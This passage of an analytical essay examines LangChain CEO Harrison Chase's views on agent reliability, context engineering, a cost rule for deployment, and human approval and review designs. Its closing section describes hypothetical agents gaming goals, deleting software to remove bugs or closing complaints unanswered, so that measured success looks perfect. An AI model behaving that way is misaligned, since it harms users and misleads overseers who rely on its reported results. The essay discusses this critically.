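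The study also followed users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default asks for approval before each action. New users turned off all approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. A company could therefore truthfully tell LangChain that its agents require approval even if its most experienced staff often turn approvals off.

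These results cover one company's models, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Anthropic also can't see everything its customers build around the model. For example, a request to pay a refund may look unsupervised in Anthropic's records even though a shop's software holds the payment until a manager approves it, and someone would have to ask the shop to find that out.

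## How Chase has interpreted the results

Chase cited the 2024 survey in at least two public statements. In *How to think about agent frameworks*, published in April 2025, he cited its finding that quality was the biggest blocker and argued from it that developers need control over what a model receives. A month later, he used the same finding to introduce *LangChain Interrupt 2025 Agent Evaluations*, a talk on testing at LangChain's first Interrupt conference. He told the audience that quality was "by far" the biggest blocker and presented evaluation as a way to get from prototype to production. LangChain makes tools for both, LangGraph for control and LangSmith for evaluation.

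In the other talks and interviews discussed below, Chase addresses the same problem without citing the survey. They include his main statements on human oversight, so he did not base those ideas on the survey data.

### From poor quality to wrong context

Chase wrote the April post in response to a guide from OpenAI, which had said that frameworks of LangGraph's kind become cumbersome as workflows grow more complex. His argument has five steps:

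1. People who build agents name performance quality as the biggest limit on putting more of them into production.
2. Agents perform poorly because the language model makes mistakes.
3. The model makes mistakes either because it isn't good enough or because it has received wrong or incomplete context.
4. "From our experience", Chase writes, it is very frequently the context.
5. The hard part of building a reliable agent is therefore getting the right context to the model at every step, and a framework that obscures what the model receives gets in the way.

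Chase lists the usual faults: short or incomplete instructions, vague requests from users, missing tools, poor tool descriptions, badly formatted tool results, and relevant information that never reaches the model. At the refund shop, the order search might return a date as 03/04, which could mean March 4 or April 3, so even a very good model could misjudge whether an order falls within the thirty-day limit.

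Only the first step comes from the survey. LangChain asked people what limited them but not what caused the limitation, so a respondent who chose quality could have had a weak model, a bad prompt or both. The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which rests on the experience of a company that sells the remedy. That experience may also be skewed, because a team whose model cannot do the job may give up or wait for a better one, while a team with a fixable prompt keeps working and asks LangChain for help. The survey's only evidence for this step is the uncounted write-in complaints about managing context.

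Poor context and a weak model can also both contribute to the same failure. Suppose a company repeats 100 failed runs with better context, and 60 succeed. It then repeats the original 100 with a stronger model instead, and 50 succeed, including 35 of the 60 that better context fixed. Only better context fixed the other 25, so the share of failures "caused by context" could be 25% or 60%, depending on whether the 35 are counted. A company with stored traces could run this kind of test, but Chase doesn't report one.

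Some case histories support him. *Production is the New Prototype* (DeVries, 2026), a report from the second Interrupt conference, says that the software company Monday.com had given its agents more than 20 tools for each product area. The agents became confused and costs soared. The next version, which showed an agent only the tools relevant to its current work, became the production system. Rippling, which makes software for managing staff, replaced a hierarchy of agents with a single one because the agents in the hierarchy had trouble sharing context. These accounts come from speakers at LangChain's own event, and DeVries's firm sells help with building agents. The models may also have improved between versions.

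Chase's diagnosis is still useful to developers, who can rarely improve a model but can always change what they give it. That doesn't mean they need LangGraph, and he concedes that some teams can do without a framework. LangChain's marketing was less careful. In *Interrupt 2025 Keynote*, the opening talk at the first conference, Chase (2025) said that "reliable agents start with the right context", then presented LangGraph as a way to control it. LangChain's *Recap of Interrupt 2025* (2025) restated this as "LangGraph is how you build reliable agents."

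### Whether better models make structure unnecessary

If models improve enough, much of the structure that developers build around them could be wasted work. Latent Space (2025), a newsletter and podcast for AI engineers, described a dispute between "Big Model" and "Big Workflows". People on the Big Model side had seen hundreds of hours of workflow tuning become obsolete overnight when a new model came out. They could also point to the very little workflow engineering in OpenAI's and Google's Deep Research products, which investigate a question at length and write a report. The researcher Hyung Won Chung had observed that added structure helps in the short term but tends to lose to less structured approaches as models scale up.

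In the April post, Chase accepted that agents which simply call tools in a loop would get better. He thought they would be enough for some applications, mainly where someone had trained the model on plenty of data from the task, as OpenAI had for Deep Research and as the large laboratories do for programming. But Airbnb, Klarna and Rakuten each handle customer support differently, and Chase bet that most business tasks also vary by company. He thought a workflow would remain simpler, cheaper and faster for many of those tasks, and expected most real systems to combine workflows and agents.

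Chase also argued that control over a model's input would matter however good the model became, because "garbage in, garbage out". It is hard to dispute that a model needs the right information. For example, no model can apply a refund policy that a shop changed yesterday unless it can find the new text. But this doesn't show that a developer, rather than the model, should decide which text to fetch. Latent Space judged Chase's argument remarkably balanced for someone with "obvious skin in the game".

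The disagreement continued as models improved. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) argued that models keep taking over the work of the software around them, and engineers then delete what the model no longer needs. *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026) argued that giving clear instructions will always be difficult, since people struggle to convey ideas even to intelligent colleagues. Breunig is editing a handbook on the subject and so has a stake in the subject's survival. Both could be right, because a model that needs no fixed sequence of steps may still need to know what its user wants.

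### When an agent is worth deploying

At the AI Engineer World's Fair, an industry conference, Chase asked why companies adopt some agents and not others. Chase (2025), in *3 ingredients for building reliable enterprise agents*, gave a rule that he had worked out partly in conversation with Monday.com's head of AI. A company should deploy an agent when

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds, *V* the value of a success, *L* the loss from a failure and *C* the cost of running the agent. Solving for *p* gives the success rate the agent needs:

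*p* > (*L* + *C*) / (*V* + *L*)

Suppose a correctly handled task is worth $100, a mistake costs $400 and each run costs $5. The agent must succeed more than 405/500 = 81% of the time to be worth running. Suppose a person then reviews each result before it takes effect. Their time raises the cost to $15 per run, but they catch three-quarters of the mistakes, which cuts the average loss per mistake to $100. The threshold falls to 115/200 = 57.5%.

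An agent that succeeds 70% of the time would lose $55 per task on average without approval and gain $25 with it. The gain depends on how good the reviewer is, if a caught mistake costs nothing further and the reviewer never rejects good work:

| | Average loss from a mistake | Cost per run | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | $400 | $5 | 81% |
| Reviewer catches 75% of mistakes | $100 | $15 | 57.5% |
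| Reviewer catches 50% | $200 | $15 | 71.7% |
| Reviewer catches none | $400 | $15 | 83% |

A reviewer who approves everything is worse than no reviewer, because the company pays for the time and gets no protection.

By this rule, some of the respondents who named quality as their biggest obstacle may have needed a design in which mistakes do less harm, rather than better context or a better model. A team with the 70% agent and no approval step would probably have given LangChain that answer. With a competent reviewer, the same agent would be worth deploying even though its own work had not improved.

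Chase suggests ways to change each term. Companies can raise *V* by choosing expensive work, such as legal research, or by giving the agent larger tasks. They can raise *p* by moving fixed rules out of the prompt and into code. In his illustration, a model prompted to do two steps in a certain order might do so 90% of the time, while a program would always run them in that order. Either step can still go wrong, because the program guarantees only the order.

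Chase also distinguishes an agent's reliability from managers' confidence in it. One LangSmith customer showed a review panel what the agent did at each step, and the meeting finished early, which Chase says almost never happens. These step-by-step records, called traces, can reasonably reassure a panel if they come from ordinary runs and somebody has checked the results, but a team seeking approval could show only its best ones.

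Averages are a poor guide to rare disasters. If one run in a thousand leaks customer data at a cost of $1 million, that adds $1,000 to the average cost of every run and makes the agent in the example far too expensive to use. A test on 200 cases would miss the problem about four times in five, since 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82. Chase thinks that people in large companies have an "outsized perception" of what could go wrong. That may often be true, but a short series of good results can't show it. The rule also leaves out harm to others unless the company ends up paying for it. For example, if the agent refuses a customer's valid claim, the customer may give up and the company may pay nothing.

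### Where a person should step in

Most of Chase's proposals for lowering *L* involve a person. For agents that work in the background, he describes four ways to intervene:

- Approve or reject an action, such as a refund payment.
- Edit the action. A member of staff corrects the amount without making the agent start again.
- Answer a question. The agent asks which of two kettles arrived broken.
- Return to an earlier step, the "human-on-the-loop" design. If the agent went wrong at step 10 of 100, it resumes from there with new guidance.

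LangChain built a screen called Agent Inbox, which holds such requests until a person responds. Chase tests these ideas with his own email agent. The agent starts work when a message arrives, but he recommends that a person approve outgoing emails and calendar invitations, depending on how comfortable the user is with it.

Chase also proposes making agents' changes reversible. Programmers save successive versions of their code, so they can go back if an agent breaks something, and Chase thinks this partly explains why agents caught on in programming first. Like a rerun, restoring an earlier version doesn't undo effects on the outside world, such as an email already sent.

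Chase warns that an agent provides no value if a person has to approve every small step. In the earlier example, ten approvals at $10 each would bring the cost of a run to $105, more than the $100 a success is worth, so even a perfect agent would lose money. He prefers to have the agent do a large amount of work and produce a first draft, which a person reviews before anyone uses it. A programming agent can propose a set of changes for review, and a research agent can write a report without sending it to clients.

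First drafts work best when checking them is much quicker than writing them. A lawyer can quickly see that a contract lacks a clause, but may need hours to tell whether a forty-page research memo omits an important case.

Chase also wants to run many more agents once they have positive value, with hundreds working in the background in response to events. The reviewer would then have more drafts to check. With the figures above, the 70% agent makes money only while the reviewer catches more than about 54% of its mistakes. A person who catches three-quarters of the mistakes when reviewing twenty drafts a day may catch less than half when reviewing two hundred, and every further task would then add to the losses.

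### More freedom for the model in 2026

By January 2026, Chase thought that a language model running in a loop and choosing its own steps had finally started to work. In *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, a LangChain investor, he credited better models and better harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that supplies things such as tools, planning and file storage. Structure that developers had once put into LangGraph was moving into tools and written instructions. Chase said the complexity was still there, but "in natural language".

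This strengthened his case for traces. A developer knows what goes into a model when a program calls it once, but by step 14 of a long run, the previous 13 steps could have added almost anything to the input. Developers can't predict the agent's behaviour from the code alone. Chase told Sequoia that they therefore need traces to see what happened and to collect test cases, and that they should also test on live use.

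Agents often do work that requires judgment, so Chase wanted people to label good and bad runs so that developers could calibrate a model judge against those labels. A later case at the ride-hailing company Lyft showed how testing can mislead. According to DeVries, Lyft's agent succeeded in 90% of tests with simulated customers but did poorly with real ones, who were less patient and often replied in one or two words.

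Chase still favoured having agents produce first drafts, because they were not reliable enough to work unchecked. He applied the same idea to agents that improve themselves. An agent could read its traces and propose a change to its instructions, which a person would then review. But he also wanted to add a process that would read the day's traces every night and update the instructions itself. He said it was still an open question how to do this safely and in a way users would accept.

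In March Chase went further, telling VentureBeat that the trend was to let the model decide "what it sees and what it doesn't see". The model could keep a to-do list, open detailed instructions only when it needed them, and choose when to condense its earlier work. Under the newer approach, developers would build an environment in which the model could find much of its context itself, whereas in April 2025 Chase had wanted them to control exactly what reached it. The Big Model side had been largely right about this, at least for long, open-ended tasks.

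Chase's explanation of why agents fail also became broader. In 2025 he said that context was very frequently to blame. In the VentureBeat interview, he said that agents fail because they lack the right context and succeed because they have it. That excludes weak models as a cause, yet in the same interview he blamed a weak model for the decline of AutoGPT, an early agent that became hugely popular and soon faded. He said it had the same basic design as the best agents of 2026, but its model couldn't run reliably in a loop. If "the right context" means whatever would have made the agent succeed, his claim is true by definition and can't help anyone choose between a better prompt and a better model.

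Chase did not think giving agents more freedom was automatically safe. He attributed the success of OpenClaw, a popular autonomous assistant, to a willingness to "let it rip" in ways no major laboratory would. He doubted that acquiring it would bring OpenAI closer to a safe version for businesses.

### Agents that cheat on their goals

On 2 November 2026, Chase published LangChain's *New context engineering challenges in late 2026* (2026). He disagreed with some engineers who had told him that all the hard problems were solved, now that nearly everyone used the same design of a model calling tools in a loop. His reason was that developers were turning to agents that run constantly and pursue broad goals. He listed five problems for which neither LangChain nor the industry had general solutions: when to interrupt the user, what to remember, how to coordinate work that finishes at different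 times, how to keep making progress towards a distant goal, and alignment.

He used "alignment" to mean that users will find it very hard to set goals that an agent can't cheat on. An agent told to remove every bug from a company's software might delete the software, because that would remove the bugs too. At the refund shop, an agent told to reduce the number of open complaints could close them all without answering them.

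Chase presents this as a problem of context engineering. In one sense it is, because a goal is part of what the model receives, and a more careful instruction would rule out deleting the code. But he also says that agents may cheat in ways nobody can anticipate, so a developer can't write a rule against every possibility. An agent may also cheat when it has all the information it needs and understands what the user would have wanted, which fits poorly with his March claim that agents fail because they lack the right context.

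Cheating also undermines the deployment rule from 2025. If the shop counts a closed complaint as a success, an agent that closes everything has a measured *p* of 100%, and under the rule the shop should use it more. A reviewer who sees only the final count would agree. Someone who read the traces could find out what happened, and an approval step could stop the agent before it deleted the code, if someone had thought to require approval for deletions.
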